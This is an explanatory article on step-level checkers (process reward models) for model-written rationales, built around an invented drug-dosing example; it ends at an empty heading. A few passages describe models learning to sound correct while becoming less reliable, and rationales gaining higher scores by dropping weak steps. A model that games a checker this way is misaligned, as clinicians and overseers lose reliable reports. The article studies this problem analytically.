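# Step-by-Step Checking of Written Rationales for High-Stakes Decisions: Omitted Steps and Plausible Errors

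## What a step-level checker does

A language model that recommends a diagnosis, a drug dose or a legal conclusion will usually also write out its reasons, called its *rationale*. A step-level checker is a second system that reads the rationale one *step* at a time, usually a sentence or an inference, and scores each step separately. A doctor or lawyer who has to act on the recommendation can then see which part of the reasoning to distrust, even when the conclusion looks fine. Some checkers are models trained only for this task, and others, called *prompted judges*, are general-purpose language models instructed to look for errors.

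Step-level checking developed in mathematics, where problems have known answers and a wrong step is usually indisputably wrong. Some of the standard methods for building checkers depend on these two conditions, and medicine and law rarely meet either.

### A dosing example

Veltracin is an invented drug. Its label, also invented, gives the usual adult dose as 400 mg every 12 hours, and half that amount for patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Creatinine clearance is a common estimate of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. When it is low, a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys builds up. The patient is a 78-year-old woman with a urinary infection and a recorded clearance of 24 mL/min, so she should get 200 mg every 12 hours. Here are a sound rationale and two flawed ones.

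| Step | Sound | Kidney check missing | False kidney value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has a urinary infection, which the label lists as a use of veltracin. | Same | Same |
| 2 | The usual adult dose is 400 mg every 12 hours. | Same | Same |
| 3 | The label halves the dose if creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. | – | Same |
| 4 | Her clearance is 24 mL/min. | – | Her clearance is 62 mL/min. |
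| 5 | She should take 200 mg every 12 hours. | She should take 400 mg every 12 hours. | She should take 400 mg every 12 hours. |

The false kidney value is a *plausible error* because it reads well and fits the text around it, but anyone who opens the chart can refute it. The rationale without the kidney check has an *omitted step*. The two sentences leading up to the dose are both true, but the conclusion needs a check that the text does not contain.

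If a model writes the same short rationale for a different patient, whose clearance really is 62, the dose is right. Someone who graded only the dose would mark the rationale correct for this patient and for every other patient with healthy kidneys.

### Outcome and process supervision

Grading only the dose is *outcome supervision*, feedback on the final answer alone. *Process supervision* is feedback on each step of the reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a language task. The researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. One model learned from outcomes. It wrote many solutions to each problem, the researchers trained it on those that ended in the right number, and they repeated this for several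 rounds. Another model learned to imitate full worked solutions that people had written.

The two models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the imitator. Human raters then read solutions with correct final answers and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the imitator's. In one case, the problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model reached the correct answer, 12, using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day".

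The size of that gap is uncertain. The outcome-trained model's error rate was 7.9% if both raters had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The imitator's ranged from 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap. This much disagreement about grade-school arithmetic suggests that raters would also have trouble agreeing about dosing. But the difference reappeared when the researchers used a separate scoring model to choose among solutions (12.4% against 4.4%), so it is probably not just noise.

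The finding may not carry over to other subjects. Uesato and colleagues expected right answers and right steps to go together more closely in mathematics than elsewhere, because a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the result wrong. Recent evidence fits this. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found mismatches between answer and reasoning to be extremely rare on a standard set of 500 competition problems, and attributed this to the huge number of possible answers, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. A dosing question may have only two or three plausible answers, so flawed reasoning is far more likely to reach the right one by chance.

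The question remains open even within mathematics. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had people annotate solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model that reached the right answer. A substantial share contained flawed steps, more on olympiad problems than on school ones. The 2026 result relied on an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on a single problem set of middling difficulty, so it does not overturn what human readers found on harder problems.

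### The score for a step

A *process reward model*, or PRM, is a checker that someone has trained to return one number for each step:

p(step t is correct | the case, steps 1 to t)

The bar means "given". In the dosing example, the case is the chart and the label, and the score for step 4 is the probability that step 4 is correct, given the case and the first four steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) both define a PRM this way. The function scores every written step but does not score omitted steps.

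Most PRMs are slightly modified language models. Gadetsky and colleagues insert a marker after each step and run the whole text through the model once. A small added network then converts the model's internal state at each marker into a probability, which serves as that step's score.

Confusingly, some authors also use "PRM" for a model that estimates the chance that a half-finished rationale will *end* in the right answer. The technical term for such a model is a value function. Its estimate can differ from the probability that a step is correct. The statement that the patient's clearance is 62 is false, so its probability of being correct should be near zero. But a careful writer who continued from that statement might reread the chart, notice the error and still arrive at 200 mg, so the chance of reaching the right answer could be fairly high.

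If step 4 is false and step 5 follows from it but gives the wrong dose, it is unclear whether step 5 should count as correct. Most datasets avoid this question by recording only the position of the first error. The probability that the first error is at step 4 is then the chance that steps 1 to 3 are all correct, multiplied by the chance that step 4 is incorrect.

Many uses call for one score for the whole rationale. Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of the false-value rationale 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.30 and 0.90, the last being high because 400 mg does follow from what precedes it. There are three common ways to combine them:

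- The *product* is about 0.25. It treats the rationale as a chain in which every link has to hold.
- The *minimum* is 0.30, the score of the weakest step.
- The *last step's score* is 0.90, and the false value all but disappears.

The choice between the product, the minimum and the last score depends on what the scores measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that the product and minimum suit scores that judge each step on its own, while the last score suits forecasts, because the final forecast already reflects all the earlier steps. In their experiments, the last score did best for models trained on forecasts and worst for models trained on judgements of correctness. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, still uses the last score to rank competing solutions.

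Multiplying the step scores tends to penalize longer rationales. Five steps scored at 0.97 each give a product of 0.86, and twenty give 0.54, even though no individual step is weaker. Deleting a step therefore tends to raise the product.

### Flagging, ranking and rewarding

The simplest use of step scores is to flag doubtful steps for a reader. The system highlights any step that scores below a chosen threshold. Two measures describe how well this works: *error recall*, the share of erroneous steps that the checker flags, and the *false alarm* rate, how often it flags sound steps or sound rationales. With a lower threshold, the checker raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors.

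The usual test of flagging is ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems in which experts have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. A checker has to identify that step or declare the solution sound. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that flags everything scores zero. The hard cases are solutions that, like the lucky dose, reach the right answer despite a wrong step. On these, every open PRM that Zhang and colleagues tested, other than their own two, located the error less than half the time on average. Their own 7-billion-parameter model located it 53.9% of the time.

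Step scores can also rank candidates. In a procedure called best-of-N, a model writes many rationales for the same case, the checker scores them all, and the system keeps the best one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, reports the best-of-N experiment that made PRMs well known. A model built on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Taking the solution with the highest PRM score gave the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model, which had learned only whether whole solutions ended correctly, and 69.6% for a majority vote among the solutions. The way of combining step scores hardly mattered here, since using the minimum instead of the product gave 77.6%.

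The researchers acknowledged that this comparison was not well controlled. The outcome model's training set was roughly ten times larger, while the PRM's consisted mostly of wrong solutions chosen because they were convincing. They therefore ran a smaller experiment, using the large PRM in place of human labellers and training every small checker on the same solutions, with only the type of feedback changed. Process supervision performed better at every amount of data. It also performed better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% against 63.8% for outcome supervision.

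This appears to contradict the 2022 study, in which the two kinds of supervision tied on final answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, because in their own results a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and does better only as step labels accumulate. All of these percentages measure final-answer accuracy, so they are good evidence that step scores help to pick out right answers. But a clinician can't learn from them how often a flag lands on the step that is actually wrong.

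A step-level checker can also supply rewards in training, so that the model writing the rationales gets credit after every step and not only at the end. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K with step rewards, against 81.8% with a reward for the whole solution. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a wider gap for a small model on the same problems, 63.7% against 53.8%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a PRM favours steps that merely look valid, the model "may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable". A dosing model trained that way would get better at writing plausible false statements like step 4.

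### Where step labels come from

A PRM learns from rationales whose steps already carry labels, and somebody or something has to supply them.

The most direct way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. Lightman and colleagues released the labels behind their result as PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and, for nearly all of the data, stopped at the first negative one. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Labelling dosing rationales this way would mean paying pharmacists or physicians at their professional rates.

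*Math-Shepherd* was an attempt to label solution steps without human annotators. To label a step, Wang and colleagues cut the solution off after it, had a model write several continuations, and compared their final answers with the known correct one. Under their "hard" rule, a step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. Under the "soft" rule, its label is the share that do, so three successes out of eight give 0.375. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. With four continuations per step, the hard rule agreed with the researchers' own hand labels on 86% of 160 steps. It became less accurate with more continuations, which the researchers attributed to false positives, because each extra continuation is another chance to reach the correct answer from a bad step.

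This method produces labels by comparing continuations with a known right answer, so it can't produce them without one. In medicine and law, there usually isn't one. A doctor treating a new patient is still trying to find the right dose, and a legal question may have several defensible answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that answers can't be checked automatically for many tasks that matter in practice. The dose a clinician actually prescribed could serve as the answer key, but a prescription only records what the clinician did, and it may be wrong.

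Even with a reliable answer key, the labels can miss omitted steps and false values. The correct dose for the patient with a clearance of 62 is 400 mg, and continuations that never check her kidney function still reach it. Every step of the short rationale is therefore labeled good, and a checker trained on such cases learns nothing about the missing check. For the patient with a clearance of 24, the hard rule marks the false value as good if even one continuation happens to correct it.

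Zhang and colleagues compared sources of labels in mathematics by training the same model on each. The model scored 40.1 F1 on ProcessBench when trained on 860,000 solutions labelled by continuation, 46.5 when a prompted judge labelled the same solutions, and 56.5 when trained on the much smaller PRM800K. When they tested the same checkers by best-of-8 ranking, the order reversed, though the differences were small (65.9%, 65.3% and 64.9%). This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues, who also judged by ranking, found their automatic labels better than PRM800K. The ProcessBench results are more relevant for a checker meant to show readers where the reasoning fails.

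*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing family of PRMs that write a critique before scoring a step. PRMs have also come to need far fewer labels. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one with neither step labels nor an answer key. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a critique-writing checker on only 3,200 solutions, each marked right or wrong as a whole, and it reached 85.2 F1 on ProcessBench.

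It is doubtful how much of this will transfer to medicine. Fan and colleagues predict that their method weakens where the correctness of the steps only loosely determines the outcome, and their results agree. Training lifted their best model by 25 points on ProcessBench but by about 5 on a benchmark of tool-using agents, which is scored differently. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, replaced the answer key with a vote, in which a model checked every step 16 times and the majority verdict became the label. The resulting PRM scored 67.5 F1, slightly above the 66.4 of a PRM whose labelling model had seen the right answers. Voting works when the labelling model can redo the algebra, but if the model does not know what the veltracin label says, all 16 of its verdicts are guesses.

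Planting errors is another way to avoid needing an answer key. The builder starts with a rationale that an expert accepts as sound, then alters or removes one step, so they know the flaw's location and type. The sound and flawed versions form a *contrastive pair*, and the clinical training recipes are built from such pairs. An earlier example from mathematics is URSA, a system listed by Zheng and colleagues, which inserts misreadings into solutions to problems with pictures. The weakness is that a *natural rationale*, one that a model wrote with no planted errors, may go wrong in ways that nobody thought to plant.

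The dosing table contains two such pairs. In the pair with the false kidney value, the label "wrong" goes on step 4, but the pair with the missing check has no sentence that the label could go on.

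## What counts as an omitted step, and why step scores can miss it

Anyone labeling omissions first needs a rule for when a step is missing between two sentences. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives a formal definition for worked solutions in mathematics.

### Leaps between adjacent steps

Write a solution as s_0, s_1, ..., s_n, where s_0 is the question and the rest are steps. A completeness test V takes two adjacent steps and returns True if the move from one to the next is detailed enough and logically sound. There is a *leap* between two steps when

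V(s_k, s_k+1) = False

The missing steps, m_1 to m_j, have to bridge the leap, which means meeting three conditions:

- V(s_k, m_1) = True, so the bridge starts from what is already written.
- V(m_i, m_i+1) = True for every adjacent pair within the bridge.
- V(m_j, s_k+1) = True, so the bridge arrives at the next written step.

The short veltracin rationale goes straight from the usual adult dose to "She should take 400 mg every 12 hours." For the patient with a clearance of 62 mL/min, two true sentences fill the gap: the label halves the dose below 30, and her clearance is 62. They lead to 400 mg, as the last condition requires. For the patient with a clearance of 24, the true sentences lead to 200 mg, so no true steps can justify the dose in the rationale. The definition assumes that the solution correctly derives its answer, and it fits omissions that don't affect the conclusion. In medicine,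 the more dangerous omissions are those where adding the missing step shows that the conclusion is wrong.

For the patient with a clearance of 24, the sentence "Her clearance is 62 mL/min" is also a bridge, but a false one. If V checks only how the steps connect, this sentence passes all three conditions, and adding it produces the false-value rationale from the dosing table. A system that fills gaps without checking the chart can therefore turn an omitted step into a plausible error.

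V has no formula, so the researchers created gaps by deleting steps from complete solutions. They started with ScaleQuestMath, a collection of about a million synthetic problems with clearly structured solutions, and kept solutions of at least six steps. They deleted one or two steps from solutions of up to ten steps, and one to three from longer ones. They never deleted the final step, and they left about a fifth of the solutions whole so that a model could learn to recognize when nothing was missing. This gave them 588,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples in which they knew the position and content of every deletion. They then trained CoT-Bridge, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, to locate each gap and write the missing steps.

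CoT-Bridge located gaps with a recall of 78.4% and a precision of 78.0%. Prompted general-purpose models did much worse, with a recall of 33.6% for a 72-billion-parameter model and 12.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These recall figures probably understate the share of gaps found. A baseline that proposed a missing step at every position could not miss a gap, yet its recall was only 79.6%, most likely because the metric gives zero to the one-fifth of solutions that have no gaps. If so, CoT-Bridge found about 98% of the gaps and the larger prompted model about 42%.

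This is an easy version of the problem, though, because the test solutions came from the same source and deletion procedure as the training solutions. In mathematics, a deleted step also tends to leave a trace, because the next line uses a number or equation that doesn't appear earlier. The short veltracin rationale has no such trace, since the 400 mg in its last line comes from the line before.

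The study mainly aimed to repair training data. After a short training run, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.6% on GSM8K when the training solutions were intact, 62.8% when one step was deleted from each, and 39.8% when up to three were deleted. Filling the gaps that CoT-Bridge found in two existing training sets raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 5.9 points, depending on the model and the data. Filling randomly chosen positions was less reliable, with a gain of 0.6 points in one comparison, against 3.4 for CoT-Bridge. *Mind the Gap* suggests that the method could extend to law and medicine, but the researchers trained it only on mathematics.

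### Which omissions are errors

People often leave out steps, usually for good reason. Aristotle remarked in the *Rhetoric* that a speaker need not mention a familiar fact, because "the hearer adds it himself". A speaker could show that Dorieus had won a contest with a crown for its prize just by saying that he had won at the Olympic games, since everybody knew what the prize was.

Arguments like this are *enthymemes*, which modern reference works usually define as arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. It is doubtful that Aristotle meant this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* points out that a short argument can still be logically complete. It interprets Aristotle's advice to be brief as a warning against starting from premises too remote from the conclusion and against spelling out everything. Its example of a remote premise is that the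 Scythians have no grape plants, given as the reason they have no flute players. Few listeners would supply the link, that flute players are found only where there is wine.

Even the sound veltracin rationale is an enthymeme, because it leaves out that 24 is less than 30 and that half of 400 is 200. A checker that flagged these omissions would flag almost every written rationale.

Hamami concludes in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* that the standard for what counts as a gap has to come from the practice of a field at a given time, because logic alone does not settle it. If a gap is any inference without an explicit formal derivation, most ordinary proofs are full of gaps. If a gap is only an inference for which no derivation is possible, a proof can go straight from the axioms to the prime number theorem without a gap, because a formal proof of that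 theorem exists. Euclid's readers accepted inferences from diagrams that mathematicians now regard as gaps. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, interviewed mathematicians about refereeing and found that they often leave gaps in proofs on purpose, while referees limit some kinds of gap.

Requiring an argument to be logically valid once its unstated premises are filled in doesn't help either. *The Problem of Missing Premises* explains that anyone can make any argument valid by adding the premise "if the stated premises are true, so is the conclusion". For the short rationale, that premise is "if she has a urinary infection and the usual adult dose is 400 mg, she should take 400 mg". The argument is now valid, but the patient with a clearance of 24 still gets twice the right dose. Filling in more informative premises can add too many. In one of the chapter's examples,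 two very simple arguments gain seven or more extra premises between them.

For a checker, it is more useful to ask where the missing content would have to come from. There are three cases:

- **The reader can infer it.** That 24 is below 30 follows from what the rationale already contains. Leaving it out is not an error, though this depends on the reader. A pharmacist can fill in steps that a patient can't.
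- **Nobody knows the content until someone checks.** The short rationale is compatible with a clearance of 24 and with a clearance of 62, and the two call for different doses. Someone has to open the chart.
- **Nobody has taken a required action.** Suppose that no one has measured the patient's kidney function. The chart then has no value to find, and no honest sentence can fill the gap. The repair is a blood test, and until the result arrives the rationale should say that the dose depends on it.

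Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a test that helps separate the inferable step from the other two. They call a premise essential if the question has exactly one valid answer with it but not without it. They wrote the test for premises missing from a question, but it also applies to rationales. A reader can still determine the dose without the statement that 24 is below 30, but not without the clearance itself. However, applying the test requires knowing the label. Someone who had never heard of the kidney rule would think the usual adult dose was enough to determine the answer.

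A gap on the page also gives readers little evidence of what the writer did. Hamami discusses the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of gaps by what the mathematician did. A mathematician leaves an *enthymematic* gap when they know the intermediate steps but don't state them, and an *untraversed* gap when they never verified that the steps follow. An *inferential* gap is a mistake, because the argument the mathematician has in mind is not a proof.

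A reader can't always tell from the text which of these gaps it contains. A model that writes the short rationale for the patient with a clearance of 62 may have used the clearance without mentioning it, or may have ignored it. The words and the dose are the same either way, but only a model that ignores clearance will give the next patient, whose clearance is 24, twice the correct dose. This is a reason to require a written kidney check even when the dose is right and an experienced reader could fill in the step.

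### No score for an absent step

A PRM scores only the steps that are written down. In the notation of *VersaPRM* (2025), a rationale of k steps gets k scores. The short veltracin rationale therefore gets three scores, for the infection, the usual dose and the recommendation, and none for the omitted kidney check.

Under many definitions of a correct step, an omission can still show up indirectly, as a low score on a later step. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a step is wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. The paper's labels apply to *prefixes*, meaning the question plus all the steps so far, and once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too.

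The short rationale contains no errors up to and including the usual adult dose, so the recommendation is the first step where a label could reflect the omission. For the patient with a clearance of 24, the recommendation is false, and a labeller who knew the right dose would mark it wrong without having to think about what was missing. For the patient with a clearance of 62, the recommendation is true, and two careful labellers could disagree about its label because it depends on whether they think 400 mg "follows" from the usual adult dose.

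For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues told labellers to accept a step only if, among other things, it "contains only computations that can be verified easily". If a solution skipped half a page of algebra, labellers could therefore give a negative label to the step that came right after the gap. The rule does not obviously help with the veltracin recommendation, which involves no computation.

Even if the labels are right, the checker has to learn to give low scores to incorrect steps that look fine. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current PRMs often score plausible but incorrect steps highly, partly because correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in the training data. In PRM800K, about 73% of the labelled steps are correct. A recommendation that repeats the usual adult dose looks highly plausible, so a PRM may score it highly even when that dose is wrong for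 the patient.

If the omitted step is the last one, there is no later step to mark. Suppose the veltracin label also called for a second kidney test after three days, and the rationale stopped at the dose. Every sentence could be true and well supported, and the plan would still lack the repeat test. The *Mind the Gap* experiments always kept the final step, so they contain no such gaps.

### How deletion raises a product score

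Product scores tend to favour shorter rationales, and the gain from a single deletion is easy to calculate. Let P be the product of the step scores, and suppose that someone deletes step k, whose score is s_k, while the other scores stay the same. The new product is

P / s_k

Deleting a step whose score s_k is below 1 raises the total above P, whether or not the rationale needed the step. The increase depends only on the deleted step's score. Removing a step that scored 0.95 multiplies the total by 1.05, and removing one that scored 0.6 multiplies it by 1.67. Deleting the steps that the checker scores lowest therefore raises the total most.

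Other ways of combining scores behave differently. In this table, the geometric mean is the T-th root of the product of T scores, which corrects for the number of steps, and the deleted step is never the last one.

| Step scores | Product | Geometric mean | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The same, with one step deleted | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
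| Four steps at 0.95 and one at 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the 0.6 step deleted | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Deleting a sound step from a uniformly sound rationale raises only the product of the step scores. Deleting the doubtful step from a rationale that has one raises the product, the geometric mean and the minimum, and leaves the last step's score unchanged, so none of the four measures penalizes that omission.

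A separate score for completeness can reverse this. Suppose that the checker also estimates the probability that the rationale contains everything it needs, and multiplies the product by that estimate. If the shortened rationale gets 0.1 for completeness, its total drops from 0.81 to 0.08, far below the 0.77 or 0.49 it had before the deletion. (This treats the full rationale as certainly complete.) More generally, if c is the completeness score after the deletion and c_0 the score before it, deletion lowers the total only when

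c < s_k × c_0

With c_0 = 1, deleting the sound step lowers the total if the completeness score falls even slightly below 0.95, but deleting the doubtful step lowers it only if the completeness score falls below 0.6. The weaker the missing step, the more confident the checker must be that something is missing. If the checker overlooks the gap and gives a completeness score of 0.9, deleting the doubtful step raises the total from 0.49 to 0.73.

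The analysis so far assumes that deleting a step leaves the remaining scores unchanged. A real PRM rescores the shortened text and may give the step after the gap a lower score. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) separates the two effects. The change in the log of the product is −log s_k, the mechanical bonus, plus the total change in the logs of the remaining scores. In the example, the next step's score would have to fall from 0.95 to below about 0.90 to cancel the bonus for deleting a sound step, and to below 0.57 to cancel the bonus for deleting the doubtful one.

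Zheng measured how much this matters when a PRM is used to choose among solutions. The experiment used seven scoring models and pools of 32 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. For each problem, Zheng took one solution, deleted a step without changing the final answer, replaced another solution in the pool with the shortened version, and checked whether the top-ranked solution changed. The top-ranked solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean for all seven models on both problem sets, by 9.6 percentage points on average.

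The effect was much smaller for a newer checker, the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues' team. In the cleanest comparison, the checker's choice changed on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems with the product and on 7 with the geometric mean. On MATH, it changed on 17 and 11 of 302 problems, respectively. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

Zheng also compared deleting a necessary step, which left a checkable gap in the argument, with deleting a restatement. The product rose less often when the deleted step was necessary, for every model on both problem sets. So the PRMs' scores for the remaining steps do seem to reflect some omissions. But the two kinds of deletion mostly came from different problems and may have differed in other ways.

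Replacing the product of step scores with their geometric mean probably reduces accuracy only slightly. On the unedited pools, the same 7-billion-parameter PRM picked a right answer on 447 of 500 GSM8K problems with both methods. On MATH, it picked a right answer on 372 of 500 problems with the product and 369 with the geometric mean. But switching only removes the general advantage that the product gives shorter rationales.

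### Three ways to label an omission

**Marking the step after the gap as wrong** needs no change to the PRM, since the label goes on a sentence that exists. But the builder has to know which later step depended on the missing one, and that isn't always the next sentence. For example, deleting the usual adult dose from the sound rationale doesn't affect the statement about the patient's clearance, but it leaves the recommendation unsupported.

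One way to know the dependencies is to generate the rationale from them. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), each step starts as a set of facts, a rule and a conclusion, which a language model translates into ordinary English. A missing prerequisite is one of the planted error types. The instructions forbid words such as "unsupported" and "assumes" in the text given to the process reward model (PRM), since a PRM could otherwise learn to detect those words instead of the gap.

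*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) applies the idea to questions whose answers require linking facts from several documents. Each step must state a single link, meaning a relation between two entities that the supplied passages support. A step disconnected from the reasoning path counts as a procedural error, so a skipped link shows up at the disconnected step. Answer accuracy rose by an average of 8.8 points when the checker corrected steps as the model wrote them.

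This requires having the right passages in advance, and even then the dependencies can be hard to establish. Kwon and colleagues discarded between 3% and 14% of the questions, depending on the dataset, because their automatic pipeline found no valid path from the evidence to the official answer.

For dosing, the larger difficulty is that the label marks the dose rather than the omitted step. The recommendation of 400 mg is correct for the patient with a clearance of 62. If it carries the same label as a false statement, the checker may learn to distrust standard doses, and a clinician who sees the flag will look for a mistake in the dose and find none. A separate label such as "unsupported" would help with this, but not with an omission at the end of the rationale.

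A **completeness label**, added at the end of a section or a whole rationale, records whether anything required is missing. Some clinical checkers are trained on such labels. The builder needs to know only that there is an omission, not which later step depended on it, and the label can cover a missing final test as easily as a missing premise. However, the label does not identify what is missing.

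Deliberately deleting steps from rationales is an easy way to create examples labeled "incomplete", but the label is correct only if the deleted step was necessary. If the builder deletes a restatement, the shortened rationale is still complete. The "complete" labels are less reliable because they assume that the original rationale included every necessary step. *Mind the Gap* starts from the observation that experts leave out steps they consider trivial. A pharmacist who checks kidney function by habit may not write it down, and a checker trained on that pharmacist's rationales would learn to treat rationales without that step as complete.

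A reader can find omitted steps by comparing the rationale with a list of required steps. For veltracin, the list might include the indication, the usual dose, the kidney adjustment and the repeat test. The comparison doesn't depend on how smoothly the text reads. Some training methods use rule lists in a similar way to reward the model that writes the rationale.

Checking a rationale against a list of required steps takes the most knowledge in advance. Someone has to write down what each type of case requires and under what conditions, and revise the list when the drug label changes. The list will miss any requirement its writers did not foresee. If it is too strict, it will raise false alarms on rationales that leave out only what any reader could infer.

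A list also has to refer to something outside the rationale. A model can satisfy the item "kidney function" by writing that kidney function is normal, whether or not anyone has measured it. To catch a test that nobody ran, the checker has to look for the result in the chart. A list can also supply training labels for the other two methods. A builder who deletes a required step from a sound rationale knows that the result is incomplete. If the list records what each step is for, the builder also knows which conclusion has lost its support.

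## How often models leave steps out

Researchers often report that omission is the most common error in language model output. The omission can be a step missing from a rationale, like the kidney check in the short veltracin rationale, or an action missing from advice, like the repeat kidney test in a plan that gives the right dose. Step-level checkers check rationales, but most of the large clinical studies count omissions from advice.

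The same mistake can fall into different categories in the two counts. Suppose a model skips the kidney check for the patient with a clearance of 24 and therefore recommends 400 mg. Someone grading the rationale would record an omission, while someone grading only the advice would record a wrong dose rather than an omission.

The omission rate also depends on whether a study counts errors or rationales. Suppose a judge reads ten rationales and finds four errors across three of them, and three of the errors are omissions. Omissions then make up 75% of the errors but affect at most 30% of the rationales.

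### Two conflicting figures for rationales

The best-known figure for omissions in rationales comes from Park, Deng and colleagues (2025). *Critical or Compliant?* profiled six vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each model saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, decided whether the conduct was morally acceptable, and explained its decision step by step. A prompted judge then checked each explanation for omissions, contradictions and hallucinations (invented details). In the 2026 revision, omissions were the most common error, occurring in about 56% to 68% of the profiled rationales, according to the text.

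An appendix to the same paper seems to contradict this. Park and colleagues repeated the profiling with one of the six models, GPT-5.2, on 50 scenarios to test whether the prompt's wording mattered. The judge found an error of any kind in only 23% of the rationales with the original prompt, 26% with a paraphrase, and 19% with a prompt that warned against the error types. A model can't have omissions in more than half of its rationales and errors of any kind in fewer than a quarter. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since the margin of error for 50 rationales is about 12 percentage points.

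Most likely, 56% to 68% is the share of *errors* that were omissions, though this is an inference and goes against the paper's wording. If it holds for GPT-5.2, omissions affected roughly 13% to 16% of its rationales. The appendix figures are also unclear, because 23% of 50 rationales is 11.5, not a whole number. They may be averages over repeated runs, or the sample may have been larger than stated.

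The ranking of error types also depends on the model. The first version of the paper covered 1,200 rationales from an older set of six models. Omissions stood at 36% to 42% for the closed commercial models, while the open models had higher rates of hallucination and contradiction.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All of these figures are based on what a judge flagged, and judges make mistakes. Park and colleagues tested their judge on rationales in which they had planted errors. It caught 79% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean rationales. Readers can use these two numbers to estimate the true rate of omissions from the observed one.

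Let p be the true share of rationales with an omission, s the share of those that the judge flags, and f the share of sound rationales that it flags by mistake. The observed rate is then

observed = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed − f) / (s − f)

If the judge flags 60% of the rationales, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.79 − 0.20), or about 68%. At that rate, 678 of 1,000 rationales have an omission. The judge flags 79% of those, about 536, and 20% of the other 322, about 64, for a total of 600, which matches the 60% flag rate. It misses about 142 rationales that have omissions, and about 64 of its flags are wrong.

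| Observed rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 68% | 81% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 56% | 61% |
| 49% | 49% |
| 40% | 34% |
| 23% | 5% |
| 19% | None (the formula gives a negative number) |

This judge's misses and false alarms cancel out at an observed omission rate of about 49%. Its estimates are too low above that rate and too high below it. When omissions are rare, most rationales are sound, so even a modest false alarm rate produces most of the flags.

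The correction therefore widens the disagreement between the two figures. If the judge flagged an omission in 56% to 68% of rationales, the true share is between 61% and 81%. If the appendix is right about GPT-5.2, the true share of its rationales with any error may be only about 5%, though the sample is small enough that it could be anywhere from zero to about 25%. The 19% result is lower than the judge's false alarm rate, so it is compatible with no errors.

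If 56% to 68% is a share of errors, the formula doesn't apply to it, because the judge's accuracy differs by error type. The judge caught 98% of planted contradictions and 99% of planted hallucinations, so its misses make omissions look like a smaller share of errors than they are. Its false alarms probably make that share look larger. When a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed the clean rationales, the two judges disagreed mainly about subtle omissions, which suggests that many of the false alarms are wrongly reported omissions.

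The inputs to the correction are also uncertain. The 79% detection rate comes from rationales in which the researchers had deleted a sentence that mattered to the verdict, and omissions in natural rationales may be harder to spot. The 20% false-alarm rate covers false alarms of every type. If only half of those wrongly reported an omission, an observed rate of 60% would imply a true rate of 72%. Changing the judge's instructions affects the estimate more. When told to look specifically for missing premises, the judge caught 90% of the planted omissions but raised false alarms on half of the clean rationales. With those instructions, an observed rate of 60% would imply a true rate of 25%.

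### Omissions from clinical rationales

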